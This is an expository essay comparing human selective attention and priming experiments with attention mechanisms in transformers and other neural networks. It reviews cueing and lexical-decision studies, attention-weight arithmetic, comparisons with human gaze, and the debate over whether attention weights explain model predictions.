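# Priming and attention as analogies for how neural networks select information

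## What priming and attention mean in psychology, and how a transformer weights information

In psychology, selective attention means favouring some stimuli, or some properties of stimuli, over others. Psychologists usually explain it by limited capacity and current goals. Priming occurs when one stimulus changes the response to a later, related one. Computer scientists gave the name "attention" to the central component of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and other researchers have since looked for priming in those models. Whether people and networks select information in similar ways, as the shared terms suggest, depends on whether "similar" refers to their behaviour, their computations or the purpose their mechanisms serve.

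The shared name "attention" is weak evidence that the psychological and computational processes are alike. Millière (2025), in *Transformers*, an entry in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, points out that findings about the mind did not directly inspire the transformer's design, and calls the label "attention" potentially misleading. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, notes that the relationship between biological and artificial attention is not always clear. A fair comparison has to start from what psychologists measured when they used the words "priming" and "attention".

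### Selective attention: the cueing task

In the best-known demonstration of selective attention, a cue shows people where to expect something. Posner (2014), in *Orienting of attention*, traces the method to J. A. Leonard, a researcher in Cambridge who in 1953 asked people to respond as fast as they could when one of six lights went out. On some trials Leonard switched off three of the lights beforehand, and so could measure how long people needed to use the hint.

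Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, applied the idea to an almost empty screen. Twelve volunteers kept their eyes on the centre, where a cue appeared. About a second later, a capital letter appeared to the left or right, and the volunteers pressed a single key as soon as they saw it, whatever the letter was. An arrow cue pointed to the letter's side on 80% of trials, while a plus sign meant that both sides were equally likely. On about a quarter of trials no letter appeared, which discouraged people from pressing early.

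People responded in 249 milliseconds on average when the letter appeared where the arrow pointed, 266 after the neutral plus sign, and 297 when the letter appeared on the wrong side. A correct cue made responses 17 milliseconds faster than the neutral sign did, and a wrong one made them 31 milliseconds slower. Eye movements do not explain the difference. In an earlier version of the experiment, Posner and two other colleagues monitored the eyes and found movements of more than one degree on fewer than 4% of trials, and those trials did not change the result. People processed the same light on the same part of the eye faster or slower depending on where they expected the letter to appear.

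To test whether attention was needed to explain the location cue's benefit, or whether any advance information would help, Posner and colleagues also cued the letter's identity, again with 80% accuracy. This made almost no difference, with responses taking 267 milliseconds for an expected letter and 270 for an unexpected one. The location cue's effect also did not seem to come from people trading accuracy for speed. When they had to choose between two responses, the cue still changed reaction times, and error rates did not differ significantly. People also could not spread the benefit at will. When the experimenters named a second likely location, responses there were fast if it was next to the most likely one and slow if another position separated the two. The team likened attention to a spotlight, which can move and perhaps widen but does not shine on two distant places at once.

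A sudden flash can also move attention, even when people expect the target elsewhere. In another version, a box at one side of the screen brightened as the cue, but the target appeared in that box only 20% of the time. People still responded faster there for the first 200 milliseconds, then became faster on the side where the target was more likely. Posner took this to show that the flash first drew attention and that people then moved it deliberately. People can also select by property instead of place. Lindsay describes experiments in which people told to look for a particular orientation became better at detecting faint striped patterns with that orientation than with any other. The failure of letter cues in the 1980 experiment therefore applies to very easy detection tasks and does not mean that people can attend only to locations.

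### Priming: the lexical decision task

In a lexical decision task, people decide whether a string of letters is a word. Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed 12 high school students two strings at once, one above the other, and asked them to press "yes" if both were words and "no" otherwise. Some pairs were words that people commonly associate, such as BREAD and BUTTER or NURSE and DOCTOR. The unassociated pairs, such as BREAD and DOCTOR, recombined the same words, so differences in word difficulty could not explain a difference between the conditions. The nonwords, such as MARB, were pronounceable and resembled real words.

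Students took 855 milliseconds to say "yes" to associated pairs and 940 to unassociated ones. Eleven of the 12 students were more than 30 milliseconds faster on associated pairs. A second group of 12 judged whether the two strings were of the same kind, both words or both nonwords. They were slower overall but also responded faster to associated words (1,055 milliseconds) than to unassociated ones (1,172), although neither task required judging what the words meant.

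A prime is the earlier stimulus, and it changes how people process the later one, the target. Both strings were on the screen together, so it is not obvious which was which. Meyer and Schvaneveldt argued that people normally read the top string first. "No" responses came 183 milliseconds sooner when the nonword was on top, as expected if people stopped there without checking the other string. If people did read the top string first, BREAD is the prime and BUTTER is the target.

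The usual explanation of the effect is spreading activation, which treats memory as a network of concepts with links between related ones. Reading "bread" activates its concept, and some of that activation spreads to "butter". When "butter" then appears, its concept is already partly active, so the person needs less further input to recognise the word. Collins and Loftus set out the standard version in 1975, building on a theory that Quillian had devised in the 1960s to represent human semantic memory in a computer, so ideas have long moved between psychology and computing in both directions. On this account activation weakens with distance, as Koriat (1981) describes, but it need not stop at the first link. "Lion" should therefore speed up "stripes" a little, by way of "tiger", even though the two are not directly linked. Earlier work had found this two-step effect when people read words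 aloud but not in lexical decisions. *Depth of spreading activation revisited* (McNamara and Altarriba, 1988) reported it in lexical decisions as well.

Meyer and Schvaneveldt also offered an explanation of their 1971 data that does not involve spreading activation. They suggested that retrieval from memory might work like reading a magnetic tape, in that only one location can be read at a time and moving to a distant location takes longer than moving to a near one. If related words are stored close together, this would also explain why people recognize BUTTER faster after BREAD. Meyer and Schvaneveldt said that their results did not directly test one explanation against the other. An experiment could do so by placing an unrelated word between the two related ones. The tape reader would then have to move away and come back, which should cancel the advantage, whereas activation at BUTTER could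 still remain.

### Inside a transformer layer

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and includes information about the token's position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer, which was built for translation and used vectors of 512 numbers. Large language models use vectors with thousands of numbers.

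This vector then runs through the whole network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. A layer's output stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

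Each layer has a set of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block, whose neurons work on each position separately. All communication between these parts, across layers and positions, goes through the residual stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally.

An attention head multiplies the stream at each position by three matrices that it learned in training, and gets three shorter vectors. The query stands, roughly, for what the current token needs, the key for what a token has to offer, and the value for the information that the head will copy if it selects that token. The head compares the current token's query with every available key by taking their dot product: it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. A large dot product means a good fit. In the notation of Vaswani and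 colleagues, with all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key (64 in their model). Longer vectors tend to give larger dot products, which would make the softmax so lopsided that training stalls; dividing by √d prevents this. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

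weight of token i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all available tokens

In a language model, the available tokens are the current one and those before it. The network sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

Suppose an attention head is processing the last word of "The river bank". In this invented example, the scaled scores are 2 for "river", 1 for "bank" itself and 0 for "The", and each value is a single number to keep the arithmetic short.

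| Token | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 10 | 6.7 |
| bank | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 5 | 1.2 |
| The | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | 8.0 |

The head's result is 8.0, and most of that comes from "river". A final learned matrix converts the result into a vector of the right length, which the head adds to the residual stream at "bank", where later layers can use it.

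Because the weights must sum to 1, a token can lose weight even if its own score stays the same. If the score of "river" rises from 2 to 3, its weight rises to 0.84 and the weight of "bank" drops from 0.24 to 0.11. The weights determine only where the head copies information from. The content it copies depends on the values, which it computes with a different matrix, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are separable.

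The neurons in the second half of the layer do something simpler. Each computes

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are its inputs, the w's are connection weights, b is a constant called the bias, and f is a fixed function. In the original transformer f leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2. Inputs of 2 and 0.4 give 1 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the neuron outputs 0.8. Inputs of 1 and 1 give −0.3, and it outputs zero. (One line of research uses the names priming, attention and phasing for parts of this equation.)

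Both calculations are weighted sums, but "weight" means something different in each. Training set the neuron's weights to 0.5 and −1, and they stay the same for every text the model processes afterwards. The neuron's output changed between the two cases only because its inputs did. The attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 apply only to one head, at one position, in one sentence. If "savings" replaced "river", the head would compute new attention weights without any retraining.

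An older line of work on neural networks has terms for this contrast. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) describes "slow" weights, which change only during training, and "fast" weights, which can change at every step of the input. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) counts the matrices that produce queries, keys and values as slow weights, and treats the fast weights as a short-term memory. These terms fit a standard transformer only loosely, because the fast weights in these papers belong to a variant without the softmax. But in a standard transformer too, training fixes how a head compares tokens, and the text then determines the result.

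"Feature selection" also has a different meaning here than in statistics. In statistics, it means choosing which input variables a model will use, for instance keeping age and blood pressure and dropping eye colour for every patient. Here, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. Feature selection is the process by which some represented features, and not others, come to influence the output, and the selection can differ for every sentence.

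*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an example from work by Templeton and colleagues on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One direction in the model responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, which shows that the model represented the bridge. To test whether this direction also influenced the output, the researchers raised its activation to ten times the normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the direction can drive the output, though at a strength that no ordinary text would produce.

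### Three kinds of match

A person and a network can match, or fail to match, in three ways. They match behaviourally if their observable responses are similar, such as when both handle "butter" more easily after "bread". They match mechanistically if the computations that produce those responses are similar too. They match functionally if the computations serve a similar purpose.

Functional and mechanistic matches map fairly well onto a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982. Marr held that one can explain any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves and why, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out those steps. Functional matches belong mainly to the first level and mechanistic ones to the second. A mechanistic match does not require the same machinery, since otherwise no program could resemble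 a brain. Behaviour is the evidence that explanations at all three levels have to fit, rather than a level itself.

Two processes can produce the same answer for the same purpose by different methods. Asked for seven times eight, one schoolchild recites 56 from a memorised table and another adds up eight sevens. Harder questions would reveal the difference, because the child who adds would take longer as the numbers grow, and the child who recites would be unable to answer thirteen times fourteen. The same method can also serve different purposes. A lecturer who combines three exam marks in the proportions 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 calculates the same weighted sum as the attention head above, but is not selecting information from a sentence.

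In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme version of the memorising child, a machine now known as Blockhead that converses intelligently by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models are not like this, because researchers have found more general mechanisms inside them, but that models also use memorised fragments and simple word-sequence statistics alongside those mechanisms. A mechanistic match may therefore hold for one part of what a model does on a task and fail for another. Millière reports that researchers also still dispute whether transformers predict brain activity because they work similarly to the brain or because of superficial correlations.

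Even comparing behaviour requires different measures for people and models. The classic experiments measured reaction times in milliseconds, but a standard transformer has no comparable reaction time because it passes every token through the same number of layers, expected or not. Researchers often use the probability that the model gives to a word, or its surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. If "bread" raises the probability of "butter" from one in eight to one in four, surprisal falls from 3 bits to 2. Treating that drop as the counterpart of an 85-millisecond reduction in reaction time is an assumption, and its strength depends on how well the evidence shows that surprisal tracks how long people take.

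## Attention layers compared with human selective attention

### How the word entered machine learning

Neural-network attention got its name from work on machine translation. In 2014 a typical translation network had an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation one word at a time. Both were usually recurrent networks, which process words in order and keep a running summary. The encoder compressed the whole sentence into one fixed-length vector, and the decoder worked from that vector. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the vector was a bottleneck, because a fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one.

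Their network kept a separate vector for every source word. Before each output word, a small network scored every vector against the decoder's current state. As in a transformer's attention head, a softmax turned the scores into weights, and the decoder received the weighted sum. When the network translated "European Economic Area" into French, the largest weight fell on "Area" for the word "zone" and then moved backwards through the phrase. After training on sentences of up to 50 words, the network scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for the older design. Unlike the older design, it did not get much worse as sentences grew longer.

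Bahdanau called the design RNNSearch, and Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the final rounds of editing. In the description of the model, the word appears in only one passage, which begins, "Intuitively, this implements a mechanism of attention in the decoder." Bahdanau has since said, in an account reprinted by the newsletter Turing Post, that the idea for the design came partly from translation exercises at school, in which a pupil's gaze moves back and forth between two texts.

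Bengio told Turing Post that the group knew of earlier networks that attended to parts of an image, and that human translators concentrate on a few words at a time. He also described the weights as a "total budget of attention" that the network can split across locations. Bahdanau says that earlier papers in cognitive science did not influence the weighted average itself. On these accounts, the group drew on human attention for an intuition about how people translate. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on fast weights in the early 1990s, says he used the term first. Turing Post credits him with similar ideas but not the name.

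In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer on attention alone, without recurrent networks. It used self-attention, in which the words of a text weight one another. Lindsay argues that this moved the mechanism further from biology. In the 2014 design, the decoder's state at each step determined which source words mattered. Self-attention in an encoder is not guided by the output in this way, and mostly serves to represent each word in its context. Lindsay suggests that its closest counterpart in psychology may be priming, since a prime also changes how people encode what comes next. The argument applies less well to current language models, where the position that computes the weights also predicts the next word.

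### Whether human attention is one thing

In *No one knows what attention is*, Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) argue that people have no single faculty of attention that a network could resemble. Psychologists use the word for searching a scene, ignoring distractions, doing two tasks at once, combining an object's colour with its shape, and staying alert over a long period. Behavioural and neural evidence distinguishes most of these abilities from one another. Hommel and colleagues also object that psychologists use "attention" for both the thing to be explained and the explanation. Some theories treat it as the bottleneck in processing, and others as the means of coping with that bottleneck. Saying that people respond faster to a cued letter because they attend to it may only rename the result. The team would drop the term and study the separate processes of selection.

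Others think the different uses have a common core. In *Does Anyone Know What Attention Is?*, the philosopher Wayne Wu defines attention as selection for the guidance of behaviour. *Attention as a Unitary Concept* (2020) is more cautious and relates about half of the word's current meanings to selection. Wu's definition might cover an attention head if the information it copies affects the output. But a definition that broad would not establish how similar a head's selection is to human selection.

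A more practical reply to Hommel and colleagues is to specify which ability is being compared. Psychologists already have terms for this. *Attention*, a descriptive taxonomy from 2022, distinguishes attention to places from attention to features, and attention that a person directs from attention that a stimulus draws. The objection from Hommel and colleagues then applies to a single verdict on whether transformers "have attention", but still allows comparisons of one property at a time.

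### Capacity, goals, salience and features

People can process only so much at once. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, about half the participants counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, see this limit as a basic difference from transformers, which process all parts of the input in parallel.

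Attention weights resemble this limit in that they sum to 1, but the sum applies separately to each head at each position. The head in the "river bank" example gave "The" a weight of 0.09, but another head in the same layer could give it 0.9 at the same time without changing the first head's weights. The vector of a token with a low weight also stays in the residual stream at its own position, where heads in later layers can read it. A low weight doesn't save computation either, because a standard head computes a key and a value for every token before it computes any weights.

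Each head does have a different kind of limit, because its result is a single vector of fixed length. A head that spreads its weight evenly over a thousand tokens passes on an average that blurs them together. Lindsay makes a similar point about the 2014 translation model, whose decoder still worked through a bottleneck, though the network rebuilt it for every word. A demanding task leaves a person with less attention for everything else. Transformers have no such shared pool, so a head that concentrates on one token doesn't affect the other heads in its layer.

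Goals also direct human attention. People's eyes take different paths over the same picture depending on whether they have to judge a person's age or guess the person's social status. Lindsay traces this control to signals from the front of the brain, which change how visual areas respond. Zhao and colleagues describe a transformer's attention as entirely data-driven, with information flowing only from lower levels to higher ones. They are right about the direction of flow, but an instruction in a prompt is also data. If a prompt begins "List the rivers", those words can change the queries, and therefore the attention weights, at every later token. A language model's attention weights can therefore depend on a goal, even though the goal enters as part of the text and no separate controller sends it back to earlier layers.

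Conspicuous things can capture attention against a person's goals. People searching for one object sometimes look first at a more striking one, as the flash in Posner's experiment briefly drew attention away from the side where the target was more likely to appear. An attention head has no separate stage for this kind of capture. A token may get a high score because its key matches the current query or because its key produces large dot products with almost any query, and the softmax is computed the same way in both cases.

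When people look for a feature, such as the colour blue, neurons that prefer blue respond more strongly across the whole visual field, and neurons that prefer very different colours respond less. An attention weight instead multiplies a token's whole value vector, so all the features in that vector grow or shrink together, which is closer to attending to a place. Lindsay finds the best match between artificial and biological attention in image networks that weight locations in this way, because attention to a place also appears to multiply neural responses there. A head can copy some features and leave out others, but its value matrix, which is fixed after training, determines which ones.

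### Feature attention built into an image network

Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, added the neural version of feature attention to a network and measured whether it helped. They used VGG-16, a convolutional network, which passes an image through 13 layers of learned filters. Each filter produces a map of where its preferred pattern occurs. For each map, Lindsay and Miller measured how far its response to each of 20 object categories differed from its average response, and called this its tuning value. To make the network "attend" to a category, they multiplied the activity in every map by

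1 + β × (tuning value for that category)

where β is the strength of attention. If β is 0.5, a map with a tuning value of 0.4 for clocks, say, responds 20% more strongly during a search for clocks, and a map with a value of −0.4 responds 20% less.

The network had to detect a category in difficult images made by overlaying two photographs or arranging four in a grid. Without attention, it was right 64.4% of the time on the overlaid images and 55.6% on the grids, compared with 50% for guessing. Applying attention at the last convolutional layer raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on the overlaid images and 22.8 on the grids. These gains are best-case figures because the researchers used the attention strength that worked best for each category. Performance fell when they reversed the sign of the tuning values, so the benefit did not come from changing activity in general.

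The same rule helped much less in early layers. Raising the activity of clock-preferring maps in one layer does not reliably raise the activity of such maps in the next. When Lindsay and Miller instead chose the multipliers by calculating which changes would most improve the final answer, attention in the middle layers worked better. They suggest that the brain may also adjust neurons partly according to their usefulness for the task, and they propose an experiment to test this.

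They also compared the network with six earlier experiments, five on people and one on macaques. In most of these, stronger attention increased both correct detections and false alarms, as it did in the network. To reproduce the average effect of a cue, the network needed a change in activity of about 5%, close to the 7% that other researchers had recorded in monkeys. The fit was worse for the macaque experiment alone, where the network needed a 12% change but the recorded neurons changed by only 3.6%.

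Later work supports the mechanism but questions part of the set-up. *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance* (2023) reports that amplifying responses improved a network's performance on a spatial attention task, while realistic shifts in which part of the image each unit responds to did not. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) points out that Lindsay and Miller replaced the network's original choice among 1,000 categories with simple yes-or-no detectors, which put fewer constraints on how attention may change the features. Lindsay and Miller also built in the resemblance to the brain and supplied the goal from outside the network. Their experiment is good evidence that multiplying feature responses helps a network find things, but not that a transformer's attention layers do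 this.

### Model attention and human gaze

Another comparison tests whether a model gives weight to the parts of a picture that people look at. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four captioning models on the same data. The encoder was either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, which treats an image as a grid of patches. The decoder, which wrote the caption, was either a transformer or a recurrent network with the 2014 attention mechanism. All four models divided each image into 196 patches and weighted them again for each word.

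The team tracked the eyes of 49 people who looked at the same 200 photographs. Twenty-seven people described what someone in the picture was paying attention to (the social task), and 22 described the scene as a whole. People differed a good deal even on the same task, where the average correlation between two people's gaze maps was only 0.27 or 0.25, depending on the task. The researchers used these figures as the ceiling for the models.

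| Encoder and decoder | Agreement with gaze, % of ceiling (social / scene) | Patches effectively in use | Correlation between maps for the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, recurrent | 89 / 89 | about 195 | 0.75 |
| Vision transformer, recurrent | 81 / 83 | about 195 | 0.77 |
| Convolutional, transformer | 74 / 60 | 91–118 | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer, transformer | 57 / 47 | 121–148 | 0.35 |
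| People | 100 / 100 | 18 / 26 | 0.66 |

The 2014 mechanism agreed best with human gaze, but it spread its weight almost evenly over the whole image. It could still score well because the measure compares only how the patches rank by weight, not how much their weights differ. The transformer decoders were more selective, though they still used at least three times as many patches as people did. Their scores also make them look better because they come from the best of 32 heads. People's maps changed moderately between the two tasks, the recurrent decoders' maps slightly less, and the transformers' maps much more, although the human figure comes from group averages and is not strictly comparable.

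Some of the agreement may come from what stands out in a picture. A 2006 formula that marks visually distinctive regions, without using a goal or language, did as well as the best captioning model on the scene task, though the model beat it on the social task. Christian and colleagues also used the weights to predict brain scans from another dataset. They expected the best results in the parietal cortex, which helps to rank places by priority, but its activity was predicted worst of the four regions. This may be partly because the people in the scanner had kept their eyes on the centre of the image and judged whether they had seen it before.

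A more basic difficulty with the comparison is that people move their eyes to find out what is in a picture, while the models receive all 196 patches at once. A diffuse attention map may agree with gaze partly because it happens to cover the places people explored. Training matters as well as design. Christian and colleagues cite work in which a vision transformer's attention resembled human gaze when the model had learned from unlabelled images, but not when the same architecture had learned to classify labelled ones.

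### Training a vision transformer on human gaze

In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) tried to bring a model's attention closer to human attention by further training ViT-B/16, a Google vision transformer that classifies images. The training used 10,000 photographs from SALICON, a dataset of where people look, recorded with a mouse instead of an eye tracker. Knights updated only the attention layers, leaving about two thirds of the model's parameters unchanged. The training rewarded the model for matching its attention map to the human one and penalised it for changing the final vector from which it classifies the image. A control model had the same training, but with each image paired with the human map for a different image.

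On 5,000 new images, the trained model agreed better with human maps than the original or the control did, on all five measures that Knights used. It also moved towards the human tendencies to concentrate on living things, small objects, and a few places in an image.

| Tendency | People | Original model | Shuffled control | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attention to living things | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
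| Extra attention to small objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |
| Spread of attention, in bits | 14.99 | 15.42 | not given | 15.38 |

The preference for small objects moved a little over two fifths of the way to the human level, the preference for living things about a seventh, and the spread of attention about a tenth. About half of the gain for living things also appeared in the control, which had never received a correct pairing of image and gaze.

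Knights argues that the model did more than copy where people look, because the training reversed the model's original preference for large objects without explicitly targeting object size. This is not conclusive, because the human maps put more weight on small objects, and a model that only imitated them would show the same reversal.

Statistical tests strongly favoured no difference in accuracy between the trained and original models on ordinary photographs, distorted ones, and objects seen from unusual angles. But the training discouraged changes to the vector behind the classification, which explains some of this stability. The stable accuracy also leaves open how much the classification depended on the attention that shifted. When Knights tried a similar procedure on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the correlation with human gaze fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and accuracy fell from 80.3%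 to 68.7%. Knights concludes that separate attention layers make this kind of training possible. But the two procedures also differed in how they measured attention and which layers they changed, among other things, so the design of the network may not be the only cause.

### Omissions under a narrow task

The failure to notice the gorilla is a case of inattentional blindness, in which people miss something plainly visible because they are busy with another task. Even experts do this. In a study of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules, 83% failed to report a small gorilla that the experimenters had added to the image, and many of them had looked straight at it.

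Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a narrow task has a similar effect on AI models. Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding, such as air trapped around a lung. The four models almost always mentioned the life-threatening finding when asked to report all significant findings. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. None of them mentioned it when told to report only the nodule. Shin found similar results with chest images, adding a star or a faint disc and telling the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything in the image.

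Like people, models given a narrow task leave out things that they report under a broader one. Shin does not think the cause is the same. The usual explanation in people is limited capacity, which transformers do not share in that form. One of Shin's experiments supports the distinction. If capacity were the problem, more questions about the nodule should have made the omissions worse. A single question reduced reports of the danger from 100% to almost none, but with three questions Claude Haiku 4.5 gave longer answers and mentioned the danger in 88% of cases. Shin concludes that the instruction narrows what a model puts in its answer. The OpenAI models fit this conclusion less well, since they continued to omit the danger in longer answers.

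One objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin replies that instructions also cause the human effect, since people miss the gorilla because they were told to count passes. That is a fair answer for the rib-counting task, where the instruction did not forbid mentioning the star. It is much weaker for the instruction to report only the nodule. A person who obeyed that instruction might have noticed everything else and not mentioned it, whereas people who miss the gorilla are typically unaware that it was there. Shin scored only what an answer mentioned, so the scores cannot distinguish things that went unnoticed from things that were noticed but left out.

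Results from larger models suggest that information outside a narrow task can remain available to the model. GPT-5 left out the danger in every valid answer under both narrow instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left it out in at least 91% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and still did so in 96% when the instruction explicitly forbade any other finding or safety warning. Someone who has not noticed the gorilla cannot decide to mention it, so at least in Opus 4.8, the finding was still available to the process that wrote the answer.

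## What attention weights in language models show and fail to show

Psychologists cannot observe attention directly, so they infer it from reaction times, eye movements and what people fail to notice. Researchers can read a transformer's attention weights directly, and they have often taken them to show which words influenced its output. This interpretation borrows psychology's assumption that attending to something means processing it more fully. The assumption holds for attention heads in some cases but fails badly in others.

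### Grammar in BERT's attention heads

Some of the best evidence that attention weights are meaningful comes from BERT, an early transformer trained to predict words hidden from a passage. BERT processes the whole passage at once, so its heads can give weight to later words as well as earlier ones. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 heads of BERT's base version, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

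For each word, Clark and colleagues took the other word that received the most weight from an attention head as that head's prediction. They checked these predictions against newspaper sentences that already had grammatical labels. Many grammatical relations are easy to predict from position alone; for example, an article often comes just before its noun. They therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for that relation.

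| Relation | Best head, % correct | Fixed-distance rule, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner and its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb ("was", "seen") | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive and noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
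| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Training on raw text, without grammatical labels, was enough for BERT to develop an attention head that links objects to their verbs. But no single head was good at grammar in general, and for some relations the best head hardly beat the rule of always choosing the word a fixed distance away. Another head linked expressions such as "she" to an earlier mention of the same person or thing in 65% of cases. By comparison, choosing the nearest mention with the same main word was right 52% of the time, and a hand-written set of rules was right 69% of the time.

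Much of BERT's attention weight, however, went to tokens with no meaning of their own. The input contained a separator token after each of two paragraphs, and in layers 6 to 10 these two tokens received more than half of the weight. They would have received about 1.6% if the weight had been spread evenly over the input's 128 tokens.

Separators don't seem to collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. If they did, heads working at a separator should spread their weight over the passage, but they put more than 90% of it on the separators themselves. Clark and colleagues suspected that a head gives its weight to the separator when its function doesn't apply to the current word. The head that links direct objects to verbs, for example, put most of its weight on the separator when the current word was not a noun. The team tested this explanation by calculating how much BERT's prediction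 error would change if each weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, changing the weight on the separators made very little difference.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, made a broader case against using attention weights to measure a word's importance. They studied an older kind of model, in which a recurrent network processes the text in both directions and a single attention layer then weights the resulting vectors to make a prediction. One such model classified a film review as negative, with an output of 0.01 where 1 means positive, and put a large weight on the word "waste". When Jain and Wallace moved the weight to other words, mainly "was", the output was still 0.01, so the large weight on "waste" did not show that the word decided the prediction.

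Jain and Wallace ran two kinds of test on classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, which were how sensitive the output is to the word and how much it changes if the word is left out. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, agreement between the weights and the sensitivity measure was 0.37 for film reviews and 0.13 or less for posts about hockey and baseball. Both figures rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with one that handles each word separately. They suspect the recurrent network causes the mismatch, because the vector at "waste" also contains information about the words around it. They also acknowledge that the other two measures are not a ground truth.

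In the second kind of test, they changed the weights and left the rest of the trained network alone. They shuffled the weights for each text 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. Shuffling often changed the output very little, and the search often found very different weights within those limits. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. Shuffling changed those predictions a good deal, probably because a few words settle the diagnosis.

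Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first kind of test and objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, bypassing the trained part of the network that computes them, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the model reduces them to one number, so it can reach the same number in many ways.

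Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. The simplest was to give every word equal weight and retrain the model. On two tasks, sorting news articles and sorting sports posts, this lowered F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. If a model does not need attention for a task, that task cannot test whether attention explains the model's answers, so they dropped both tasks. They next trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights varied considerably for hospital notes of patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less surprising.

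In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights would be useful to a different model. They built a simpler network that processes each word in isolation and made it combine the words using weights fixed in advance. For the fourth test, they trained an "adversary", a complete model that learned to copy the original's predictions while using different attention weights. They also tried the adversary's weights in the simpler network.

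| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights worked better than the first two alternatives on all four tasks, though only slightly better for film-review sentences. They must therefore contain some information about which words matter, and that information is not specific to the model that produced them. The adversary's weights were much worse guides on every task except anaemia. Still, Wiegreffe and Pinter did train adversaries that classified about as well as the original with clearly different weights, though the differences were less extreme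 than those in the earlier search.

The two papers are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction does not depend on one particular set of weights, so no single set can be the only possible explanation of it. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights are far from arbitrary. They concluded that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether the explanation must be faithful to how the model reached its answer or only plausible to a reader. Comparing attention weights with the mechanisms of human attention requires a faithful explanation.

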